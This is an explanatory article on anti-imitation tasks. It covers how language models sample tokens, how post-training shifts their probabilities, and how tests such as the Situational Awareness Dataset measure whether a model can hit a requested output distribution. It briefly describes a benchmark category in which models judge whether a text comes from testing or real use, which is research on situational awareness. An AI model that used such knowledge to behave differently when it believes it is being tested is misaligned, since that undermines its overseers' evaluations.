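# Anti-imitation tasks: testing whether language models can follow instructions about their own outputs instead of continuing likely text

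## How language models predict text and how their answers are drawn

An anti-imitation task is a test that a language model fails if it continues the text the way its likely author would. One such task asks a model to answer a question with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Another asks it to stop a repeating pattern at a stated point. The results are evidence about how well a model can follow instructions about its own outputs, and whether it holds and uses any information about itself. Both questions depend on how a language model produces an answer.

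### Tokens and prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Words can be split in odd places, so a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

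In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of mostly human text. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, summed over the text. A probability of 0.9 for that token adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. A base model is a language model that has had only this training.

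A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in which human authors continue a text. Suppose that after a certain opening the training text has "tea" in 70 cases out of 100 and "coffee" in the other 30. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. An even split raises the loss to 0.69. Giving "tea" a probability of 0.9 raises it to 0.76, because the loss is high in the 30 cases where "coffee" appears.

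Most openings longer than a few words occur only once in the training text, so a model cannot learn how often each continuation occurs by keeping a tally for every opening. It has to generalise, which makes the match approximate, but there is a good argument that it should hold on average. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where it gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%. Lowering that probability whenever it stands at 70% would reduce the loss, and training should already have found such a simple correction. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which their measure of the mismatch equals the slope of the loss when one rescales the model's more confident probabilities. If the mismatch is not zero, the loss can therefore still fall. A model without such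 a mismatch is called *calibrated*, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

A base model's output matches what people write, including their mistakes, so it isn't necessarily true or useful. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, they argued that predicting human text differs from many of the jobs people give to models, and that it may train the wrong behaviour for some of them.

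### From scores to one drawn token

The network does not compute probabilities straight away. It turns the context, meaning all the tokens so far, into a list of numbers, and compares that list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them:

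probability of a token = exp(its logit / T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user or the company running the model sets. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a mathematical review of the field, gives an example with three candidate tokens, "cat", "ball" and "car", whose logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities. Temperature 0.5 doubles every logit before the same calculation, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1.22.

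| Candidate | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.864 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.117 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more probable but doesn't change the order of the candidates. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the top token has nearly all the probability, and at very high temperatures all tokens approach equal probability.

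A piece of software separate from the network, called the decoder, then picks a token. As Hydari and Iqbal describe it, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. In the example at temperature 1, "cat" covers the line up to 0.659, "ball" the part from there to 0.901, and "car" the rest. If the generator produces 0.80, the decoder picks "ball". At temperature 0.5, the network's scores are the same, but the stretch for "cat" runs to 0.864, so the decoder picks "cat" for the same 0.80.

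The randomness in a language model's output comes from drawing each token. The network produces the same logits every time if the context, parameters and numerical conditions are fixed. If the random number generator's starting state is also fixed, the text will be the same too. On a commercial service, the way requests are grouped on the hardware can change the logits slightly.

Decoders often also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Under the top-p rule with a threshold of 0.9, the decoder keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example at temperature 1, this removes "car" and raises the probability of "cat" to 0.731. The frequencies of a model's answers can therefore differ from its probabilities even when everything is working correctly.

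The decoder then adds the drawn token to the context, and the network computes new logits for the next draw. This repeats until the answer is complete, so one early draw can change everything that follows. Each token comes from a finite list, but the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of length twenty.

### What post-training changes

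A base model treats a question as text to continue. It may continue with an answer, or with a second question, as in an exam paper. It treats an instruction the same way. Post-training, which usually has several stages, turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example answers selected by the developers. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the examples are much narrower in range and better behaved. Reinforcement learning departs further from imitation because it grades answers the model produces itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process: the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and an update makes high-reward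 answers more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of answers people preferred relative to ones they rejected.

A penalty keeps the new model near the old one. It is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, multiplied by a weight β. Krishnamurthy gives the ideal outcome of trading reward against this penalty in closed form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). If two answers were equally likely before, one has reward 1 and the other 0, and β is 0.5, the odds become 7.4 to 1, or 88% against 12%. How often human authors would have written an answer still affects its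 new probability, through its old probability, but now the reward does too.

The starting point also matters because a reward can only strengthen answers that the model produces. Clay and colleagues trained models to write out a particular film quotation, rewarding them only for the full quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to do so reliably, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. When they gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour that was almost absent at the start, so the obstacle was the all-or-nothing reward, not a fixed limit on post-training.

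Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, distinguish pretraining from post-training in terms of feedback. During pretraining, the model's outputs don't affect the text it receives next, so training doesn't reward it for taking their consequences into account. Post-training typically trains only the assistant's side of a conversation, and often selects answers for something other than their likelihood as text. An assistant is therefore no longer a pure predictor of human text. It still computes logits and draws tokens from the resulting probabilities, but those probabilities now reflect what earned reward as well as what people write. They also tend to be more uneven. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities for the first token of an answer grow steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning.

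A model's default output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible answers to a prompt when it isn't instructed to change them. For example, an assistant asked to name a colour might answer "blue" in 80 out of 100 separate runs. The distribution is over answers, not tokens. "Blue" and "I'd go for blue" are different token sequences but the same answer, so the default probability of blue is the total probability of all the sequences that mean blue. Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model's confidence in a similar way, by drawing many responses to one question and grouping those with the same meaning.

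### Chain of thought

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The decoder draws this text token by token, like any other text, and it becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

The text a model writes before its answer can have a large effect on that answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", with no commentary. In ten trials it returned "2" or "3". The company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, first spelled out the word one letter at a time and then gave the correct answer, 1. Spelling out the word adds its individual letters to the context, which previously contained the word only as chunks such as EEP.

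A chain of thought also changes where the randomness in an answer comes from. Without one, the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" follow directly from the prompt. With one, the overall probability of "heads" is an average over all the chains the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a chain ends with a decision to answer "heads", the probability of "heads" at the next step may be close to 1, and the random draw happened earlier, in the wording of the reasoning. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that probabilities measured after a chain of thought describe the model given that particular chain, not its initial choice. On difficult mathematical problems, though, Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model usually has no settled answer to predict until it finishes reasoning.

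### Instructions about probabilities

Suppose a user tells a model to answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time, and to answer immediately. If each word is a single token and the temperature is 1, the model complies by giving "heads" a logit about 0.85 higher than that of "tails", with all other tokens far below. Random sampling by the decoder then produces the 70/30 split. At temperature 0.5, the same gap yields "heads" 84% of the time, and the model would need a gap of about 0.42 to comply.

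The network does not receive the temperature as an input. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes tests in which Google's Gemini model wrote a sentence and then estimated its own temperature from it. The model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When it was right, it reasoned that an odd sentence suggests a high temperature and a bland one a low temperature. It was inferring the temperature from text it had already written, which a model can't do when its whole answer is one word.

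Words and tokens do not always correspond as neatly as in the coin example. Gu and colleagues mention the actions "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the intended split has to appear one token later. They describe the model as having to inject exact probabilities into a step outside it.

The network's internal activity carries some information about its own probabilities. Asvin G. and Lindsey examined this activity in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and could read from it the entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. But pushing the activity towards higher or lower entropy changed the output only slightly, so the signal they found seems to reflect the entropy more than control it.

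The model sets the probabilities, and the decoder draws the answer. When the decoder draws "heads", only the word enters the context, and it looks the same whether its probability was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.99. An instruction to answer "heads" 70% of the time therefore concerns a probability that never appears in the text the model produces.

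## What makes a task anti-imitative

A task is anti-imitative if a perfect imitator of human writers would fail it. A perfect imitator is a model that produces each continuation of a prompt as often as the people who wrote its training text would. Real base models only approximate this, but anyone who knows what people write after a given prompt can work out how a perfect imitator would score.

The prompt here includes the instruction. Otherwise, almost any task would look anti-imitative, even answering in French, since English text usually continues in English. With the instruction included, a French answer is likely because the training text contains many people answering such requests in French.

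It is easy to run together three conditions that a task may meet:

- The correct answer is an unlikely continuation. A perfect imitator gives all the acceptable answers, added together, a low probability.
- The task requires a property of many answers. Nobody can mark one answer by itself: "heads" is neither right nor wrong as a reply to an instruction to say "heads" 70% of the time.
- Success needs a fact about the model itself. The right output changes if a different model takes the test, or if the same model runs under different settings.

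A perfect imitator is guaranteed to fail only when the task requires an unlikely answer. When a task requires many answers to have some property as a group, the imitator fails only if people's pooled answers lack that property. When a task requires a fact about the model, the imitator fails only if the training text doesn't supply that fact.

| Example | Are the correct answers unlikely? | Does marking need many answers? | Does success need a fact about the model? | Would a perfect imitator fail? |
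|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two words 70/30 | No | Yes | The temperature, if it can vary | Yes, unless people happen to split 70/30 |
| Breaking a number sequence on instruction | Yes given the numbers alone, perhaps not given the instruction | No | No | Only if authors rarely follow such instructions |
| Misquoting a proverb on instruction | Yes given the proverb alone, perhaps not given the instruction | No | No | Only if authors rarely follow such instructions |
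| Flipping a fair coin | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the authors favour heads |
| Telling a joke with a surprise ending | Each ending is unlikely, but surprise endings as a group are not | No | No | No |

### Unlikely answers

An answer can be rare text and still be the likely continuation of a prompt. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a coded message has one correct decoding, however odd the message is. A model that perfectly imitated people who decode ciphers correctly would give that decoding a high probability.

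Real models decode shift ciphers less accurately when the message is improbable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where probability should not matter, and found strong evidence for it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the test on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. A low score on improbable answers therefore doesn't prove that a task is anti-imitative, because a model can favor common text even on a task where perfect imitation would succeed.

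The broken number sequence is harder to classify. Suppose a prompt lists 5, 10, 15, 20, followed by an instruction to write two more correct terms and then one that doesn't fit. Given the numbers alone, 35 is the obvious seventh term and 41 is very unlikely. But a person answering this exercise would probably follow the instruction. Any number except 35 satisfies it, so the acceptable answers may together be very likely even though each is rare. Whether a perfect imitator fails therefore depends on how people respond to instructions like this one, rather than how they continue number sequences.

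After "the early bird catches the", the word "worm" is close to certain. A model told to alter the proverb still has human examples to copy, because writers have twisted proverbs for comic effect since Aristophanes. Some of the twists are now familiar themselves, such as "the second mouse gets the cheese". The model has fewer examples to copy if it is told to use a particular dull ending, such as "the early bird catches the ladder". The contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran included Memo Trap, which uses familiar phrases, and Pattern Match Suppression, which uses repeating patterns.

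Jokes are a weaker example of an anti-imitative task than they seem. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computer-generated humour, argues that training a model to produce likely text works against the incongruity that humour needs. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) cites earlier findings that funny headlines are less predictable than others, and that replacing their improbable words with predictable ones can remove the humour.

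But people write jokes, so surprise endings are in the training text. Suppose a set-up has 1,000 possible punchlines, each with a probability of 0.09%, and one flat ending with a probability of 10%. A decoder that always chose the most likely ending would choose the flat one, while a decoder that sampled endings in proportion to their probabilities would produce a punchline 90% of the time. The survey's objection therefore applies to always choosing the most likely text, but not to a perfect imitator, which would be surprising as often as human joke writers are.

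The surprise can also come earlier than one expects. *Dark & Stormy* counted the tokens that fell outside a model's 1,000 most likely choices. In standard collections of humour, these tokens were more common in the first half of the sentence, with only a small peak at the end.

### Properties of many answers

For a 70/30 choice between two words, *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) distinguishes the requested split from the model's token probabilities and from how often each word appears in its answers. A person who answers such an instruction once writes only one word, which doesn't show the requested split.

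A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the authors do as a group. If nearly everyone told to say "heads" 70% of the time writes "heads", the imitator also writes "heads" nearly every time and fails. If 70 authors in 100 write "heads", the imitator passes even if it can't control its probabilities.

Flipping a fair coin is the clearest example of a task that a model would fail by imitating people, because there are data on what people do. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) compared several models with earlier experiments on people. When people make up a sequence of coin flips, about 80% start with heads. In one experiment, the share was 87% when the instructions mentioned heads first and 67% when they mentioned tails first. A model that imitated these people perfectly would say "heads" about 80% of the time, 30 percentage points above the target of 50%.

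The models, which are now several generations old, were at least as biased as people. When sampled at temperature 1 and told to flip a fair coin, the Qwen model answered "heads" 81% of the time, GPT-4 89% and GPT-3.5 90%. Gemma and two Llama models always answered "heads". Most of these models would have given fairer, though still biased, answers if they had imitated people better.

Whether marking needs many answers also depends on how the tester collects them. If the tester runs one prompt many times in independent calls, no single text contains the split. In batch generation, the model writes a hundred samples in one response, so that response can show the split, and a person could write such a list by hand and check the count.

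A task can also depend on many answers without requiring any control over probabilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 abilities that it groups under awareness, including one called self-image. For self-image, the model answers each question about its preferences ten times, and its score is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. Ten identical answers get the full score of 1, and an even split between two answers gets 0.5.

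The self-image test is anti-imitative, although it isn't called that. Suppose half the authors in the training text prefer summer and half prefer winter. Each author has a fixed favourite, but a perfect imitator of the whole group would pick at random on every run and score about 0.55 on average.

### Facts about the model

The right answer to some tasks depends on which model is answering. Two models with different vocabularies can split the same word into different numbers of tokens, so the correct token count can differ between them. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) includes tasks where a model must estimate aspects of its own behaviour because it can't run itself to find out.

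General knowledge about language models may not be enough for an anti-imitative task. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses the philosophical idea of self-locating knowledge. For example, Brad Pitt could know facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model might know how developers test models of its type and fail to apply this to itself. But a task that needs a fact about the model isn't necessarily anti-imitative, because if the training text states the fact in the right form, the model can answer by repeating it.

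The two probability tasks differ in whether the model needs information about its temperature. A fair coin needs equal logits for "heads" and "tails", which give equal probabilities at every temperature above zero, so a model can pass without this information. For a 70/30 split, the right gap between the logits changes with the temperature, so the model needs the information, but the network doesn't receive it as an input. If testers fix the temperature at 1 for every model, this need disappears.

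A model can pass a 70/30 task at a known temperature without using information about its default output distribution, though it might use it. Suppose one model outputs "heads" 80% of the time by default, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39, and another does so 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85. To correct their defaults, the first model would have to lower its gap by 0.54 and the second would have to raise its gap by 0.44, so each would need information about its own starting point. But either model could instead have learned to turn the words "70% of the time" directly into a gap of 0.85, whatever its default.

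Pattern breaking requires even less information about the model. To depart from 5, 10, 15, 20, a model needs only information about how such sequences normally continue. The task would require information about the model if the instruction were to give the continuation to which that particular model assigns the lowest probability, because another model might rank the continuations differently.

### The label depends on the training set

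A perfect imitator copies whoever produced its training data, so a task is anti-imitative only relative to a particular training set. *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, an online discussion, objects to the word "imitator" for these models, but it quotes a definition of their training objective that also depends on the training set. Under that definition, the model learns to predict according to the distribution of its training data, whether the data are text, code, pixels or game states. At temperature 1, perfect prediction and perfect imitation produce the same text, so the term "anti-imitative" applies whether the model is called a predictor or an imitator.

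For example, a coin-flip task with the same prompt and the same correct answer can be anti-imitative or not, depending on the text used for comparison. A 50/50 split is anti-imitative relative to text in which people invent coin flips, but imitating a large record of real coin tosses would produce it.

There is direct evidence of such a reversal in how assistants talk about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the published training texts of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The stock sentence in which a model denies being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards. For OLMo 2, that set held about 0.6 billion tokens, roughly one for every 7,000 of the 4 trillion in pretraining. A denial is therefore an unlikely reply given the pretraining text but a likely one given the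 dialogues.

A claim that an output is unlikely under the base model is therefore incomplete unless it names the model. As Šekrst notes, Pythia's training text predates the wide availability of AI assistant transcripts, while OLMo 2's pretraining text includes them. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately mixing instruction-style examples into the later stages of the model's pretraining, which used about 8.2 trillion tokens in total. Such a base model has learned from text in which someone gives an instruction and an assistant obeys it. Breaking a number sequence on instruction may be much less anti-imitative relative to A.X K2's training text than to Pythia's.

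A training set can teach a property that no single text in it displays. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) improved models' control over their outputs by training them on single random draws with the ordinary next-token loss. Each example contained one number, but together the numbers followed the specified distribution, and this loss rewards a model for matching that distribution. After enough of this training, a model that produces the specified distribution is imitating its training set.

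### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The name "anti-imitation" comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark that Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Situational awareness here means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it or using it in earnest. SAD has more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, grouped into seven categories. The presentation slides *The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) for LLMs* arrange the categories under three aspects.

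| Aspect | Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Facts | Answer questions about itself and about language models |
| Self-knowledge | Influence | Judge which plans a language model could carry out |
| Self-knowledge | Introspection | Report on its own processing, such as token counts |
| Inferences | Stages | Judge whether a text comes from training, testing or use |
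| Inferences | Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from someone else's |
| Actions | Identity leverage | Follow whichever instruction applies to an AI |
| Actions | Anti-imitation | Control its output, or depart from a pattern |

Anti-imitation belongs under actions because the model has to act on the relevant knowledge. A model could describe language models accurately and still fail to control its own output, or the reverse.

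The category contains two tasks. In the output-control task, which has 200 questions, the model picks two words and produces them with specified probabilities, such as 60% and 40%. The tester checks whether the model's output distribution matches the instruction. Since the model chooses the words itself, it has to use the same two in every run and also get the split right. When it answers immediately, the network computes the same logits each time, so the model has to put nearly all the probability on two tokens at once rather than coordinate separate runs.

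The slides relate this task to introspection, in which a model reports on one of the intermediate states between its input and its output. An output-control instruction instead specifies a state for the model to produce, one in which two words share the probability. Training on any one example can't solve the task, but the slides' broader claim that training on examples can't solve it is too strong, given Baldelli and colleagues' result.

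In the other task, which has 112 questions, the model follows a pattern, such as a number sequence or famous quotation, for a stated number of steps and then departs from it. The answer is correct only if a base model gives the new ending a low probability. This is a sensible way to avoid arguments about what is surprising, and it tests the unlikely-answer condition directly. But it measures how unlikely the ending is according to one base model. A person given the same instruction might well have written an ending just as odd, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model did something that has no example in its training text.

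Each answer in SAD gets full credit or none. The overall score is the average of the seven category scores, weighted equally, so the 312 anti-imitation questions determine about 14% of the score even though they are less than 3% of all questions.

### What the short version leaves out

Many testers use a smaller version, SAD-mini. According to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the benchmark's page in a public collection of evaluation code, SAD-mini has 2,904 multiple-choice questions in five tasks. Two tasks cover facts, two cover stages and one covers influence. SAD-mini omits both anti-imitation tasks and everything else under actions.

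It is understandable that output control and pattern breaking were left out, because they are harder to score than multiple-choice questions, which need only one run and an answer key. Scoring output control requires the model's probabilities or many samples, and scoring pattern breaking requires a base model. SAD-lite, a version between SAD-mini and the full benchmark, covers 13 of the 16 tasks, but Inspect Evals has implemented only SAD-mini.

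Recent SAD scores therefore usually don't measure anti-imitation. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a page that tracks scores over time, reports 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. It uses SAD-mini because the full benchmark is costly to run and has no leaderboard with recent models. The score measures how well the model knows facts, recognises stages and judges plans. A model could score 85% and still be unable to produce a 60/40 split. AwarenessBench has the same gap. Li and colleagues reused SAD items on influence, self-recognition and stages in their tests of 18 models, but none from the anti-imitation category.

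The short version might still be informative, because Inspect Evals notes that models rank in much the same order on the different versions of SAD. But anti-imitation is only a seventh of the full score, so a model could rank quite differently on it without much effect on the overall order. General ability could also produce the agreement. If better models do better on most tests, matching ranks are weak evidence about any one skill. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and questions whether the benchmark measures situational awareness specifically.

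The public results for the full benchmark are old and incomplete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, a page of question-by-question results, lists 24 models, and its newest dated entries are o1-preview and o1-mini from September 2024. Only 11% of model-question pairs have a result. The averages are also hard to compare. An undated GPT-3.5 Turbo entry ranks second with 0.67, while a dated version of the same model has 0.40, which suggests that the two averages cover different questions.

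Evidence on how current models handle anti-imitation tasks therefore has to come from work outside SAD. There is now a good deal of evidence on tasks that ask a model to sample from a specified distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), for example, compares models' samples with known distributions. In some of its tasks, the prompt doesn't name the distribution, so the model has to infer it from a description or a piece of code before sampling from it.

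## How to tell whether a model has produced a specified distribution

A tester needs many runs to tell whether a model outputs "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time. A model with the right probabilities gives ten "heads" in a row about 3% of the time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent a 70/30 instruction 200 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the more likely answer every time. A model with the right probabilities would have about a 1 in 10^31 chance of doing this. They point out that an evaluation that makes one call per question can't detect this failure.

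### Reading probabilities and counting answers

A tester can read the probabilities the model gives to "heads" and "tails", or run the prompt many times and count the answers.

Reading the probabilities takes one call and has no sampling noise. Jang and colleagues requested GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities, kept the tokens that were valid answers, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. This method can detect effects that counting misses. For example, the 70/30 instruction moved GPT-4o further from the target, but counting didn't show this because the model gave the same answer in all 200 runs with the instruction and all 200 without it. The gap between the top two logits was 6.50 without the instruction and 14.75 with it, while a 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85. At a gap of 14.75, the less likely answer would appear about once in 2.5 million runs.

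To read the probabilities, however, the tester needs access to them, and has to add up the probabilities of several token sequences if the model can word an answer in several ways. The raw probabilities also leave out anything the decoder does afterwards, such as discarding unlikely tokens. Counting includes the decoder's effects because it uses the answers that a user would receive.

For models that reason before answering, counting sampled answers is the only practical method. The answer probabilities measured after one chain of thought could be close to 1 or 0 even if the model follows the 70/30 instruction perfectly. The tester would have to average them over many sampled chains, which means running the model many times anyway.

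For this reason, Gu and colleagues counted sampled answers in their main experiments. When they read logits, they switched off the models' reasoning and told them to output a digit immediately. This measures how a model behaves without reasoning, which may differ from how it behaves in normal use.

Counting also requires a rule for extracting the answer from the text. In their survey experiments, Jang and colleagues excluded responses that they couldn't parse. A distance calculated this way describes only the parsed answers, so a model could score well even if it often failed to answer.

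### Independent calls and batch generation

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions and collected samples in two ways. With independent calls, they sent 1,000 separate requests for one number each, and no call had access to the others. With batch generation, they asked for 1,000 samples in one response.

Independent calls test output control directly. The prompt is the same each time, so every answer comes from the same probabilities, and the share of each answer approaches its probability as the number of calls grows. Zhao and colleagues describe the expected error as a fixed gap between the model's distribution and the target, plus noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of calls. They also report that the error with independent calls drifted upwards as they made more calls. The number of calls can't have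 caused this, since no call depends on how many others there are. Chance or a change in the service is more likely.

In batch generation, the model can use what it has already written. If the target is 70% heads, it could write "heads" seven times and "tails" three times, then repeat the sequence. The shares would be exactly right even if the model could never give "heads" a probability of 0.7. Success in a batch therefore shows that the model understands the target and can keep a rough count. If the same model fails with independent calls, it has trouble setting the probabilities despite understanding the instruction.

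GPT-4o's results show a clear sign of such bookkeeping. Jang and colleagues asked it for ten lists of 20 numbers, with each number from 1 to 5 equally likely. The combined lists matched the target exactly, which means they contained 40 of each number. Random draws would do this about once in 28,500 attempts.

The order of the samples gives further evidence. Autocorrelation measures how strongly values a fixed number of places apart are related, and for independent draws it is close to zero. Gu and colleagues found batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, in which the values repeated every ten samples. Writing the digits 0 to 9 repeatedly gives each digit an equal share, but makes the next digit predictable. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) found the same trade-off in a small Llama model, where independent sampling had high error and batch sampling had high autocorrelation.

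Gu and colleagues also ran batches repeatedly and found that the first values of the batches didn't follow the target distribution. The model has no earlier values to balance against when it generates the first one, so that value is much like the result of an independent call.

In another of Gu and colleagues' designs, each call produced one value, but the calls were not independent because the prompt listed all the earlier values. The model tended to avoid values it had recently given. When the target was uniform, the share of each value was reasonably accurate, but the model could have achieved this by using the listed values, as it can when it generates a batch in one call.

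Batch length also matters. Gu and colleagues found that models often wrote the wrong number of values. Zhao and colleagues found that the error in batches first fell, as models corrected earlier imbalances, and then rose in very long responses. A result for a batch of 100 values may therefore not hold for a batch of 1,000.

### Four measures of the error

Let P(x) be the observed share of answer x and Q(x) the share that the instruction specifies. The most direct measure is total variation distance:

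TV = ½ × the sum over all answers of |P(x) − Q(x)|

If a model always answers "heads" on the 70/30 task, its shares of "heads" and "tails" are each off by 0.30, so the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The distance is the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change to match the target. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

A total variation distance is hard to interpret without knowing the target distribution. A model that always gives the more likely answer scores 0.30 on a 70/30 target but only 0.10 on a 90/10 target. Jang and colleagues count a distance above 0.20 as a failure. A model that ignored a 70/30 target and split its answers evenly would score exactly 0.20 and just avoid failing.

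Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on the KL divergence, which is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)). KL gives a different result if P and Q change places, and it becomes infinite if the model gives an answer that the target rules out. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

For the model that always answers "heads", M is 0.85 for "heads" and 0.15 for "tails". The first KL term is ln(1 / 0.85) = 0.1625. The second is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.85) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.15) = 0.0720. The divergence is half their sum, 0.1173, out of a maximum of ln 2, or 0.693. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1 and the same failure scores 0.169, so a reported value means little unless the reader knows the base.

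This value identifies a complete failure in published results. Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested GPT-4o without the random-string prompting method they propose in *String Seed of Thought*. They told it to choose "heads" with probability 0.3 and "tails" with probability 0.7, in ten sets of 100 calls. Its baseline divergence was 117.28 thousandths, the value for always giving the 70% answer, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the sets. GPT-4o must have answered "tails" in all 1,000 calls, because a single "heads" in any set would have changed the result.

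The baseline prompt told GPT-4o to think carefully before answering, so it didn't fail for lack of a chance to reason. DeepSeek-V3 got the same score, again with no spread, on a three-way choice with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Always giving the 70% answer produces a score of 117.28, no matter how the target divides the other 30%.

The chi-square test uses counts instead of shares. If O(x) is the number of times answer x appeared and E(x) is the expected number, then:

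χ² = the sum over all answers of (O(x) − E(x))² / E(x)

If the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, 100 answers of "heads" give a chi-squared statistic of 30² / 70 + 30² / 30 = 42.9. With two possible answers, a model that samples correctly from the target exceeds 6.63 in about 1% of tests, so a test at the 1% level rejects any higher result. For continuous distributions, Zhao and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which depends on the largest gap between two cumulative curves.

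Wasserstein distance is useful when the answers are numbers, because it takes into account how far apart they are. If F_P(x) and F_Q(x) are the shares of answers at or below x, then:

W₁ = the area between the curves F_P and F_Q

The Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. If the target is always 6, a model that always answers 7 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, while one that always answers 10 has a distance of 4. Both have a total variation distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the answers, so values for different distributions aren't directly comparable.

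If the target is 70% "heads", and "heads" counts as 1 and "tails" as 0, a model that always answers "heads" has a Wasserstein distance of 0.30. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on a choice with a 70% target, and five scored 0.32. The score was probably 0.32 rather than 0.30 because the researchers compared the models with 1,000 randomly drawn reference samples instead of the exact target. If 680 of those samples were 1, a model that always answered 1 would score 0.32.

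The table applies these measures to a 70/30 target. With "heads" coded as 1 and "tails" as 0, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance in every row.

| Observed split, heads/tails | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square, 100 calls | Chi-square, 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.30 | 0.1173 | 42.9 | 428.6 |
| 80/20 | 0.10 | 0.0067 | 4.8 | 47.6 |
| 73/27 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
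| 50/50 | 0.20 | 0.0210 | 19.0 | 190.5 |
| 0/100 | 0.70 | 0.3420 | 233.3 | 2,333.3 |

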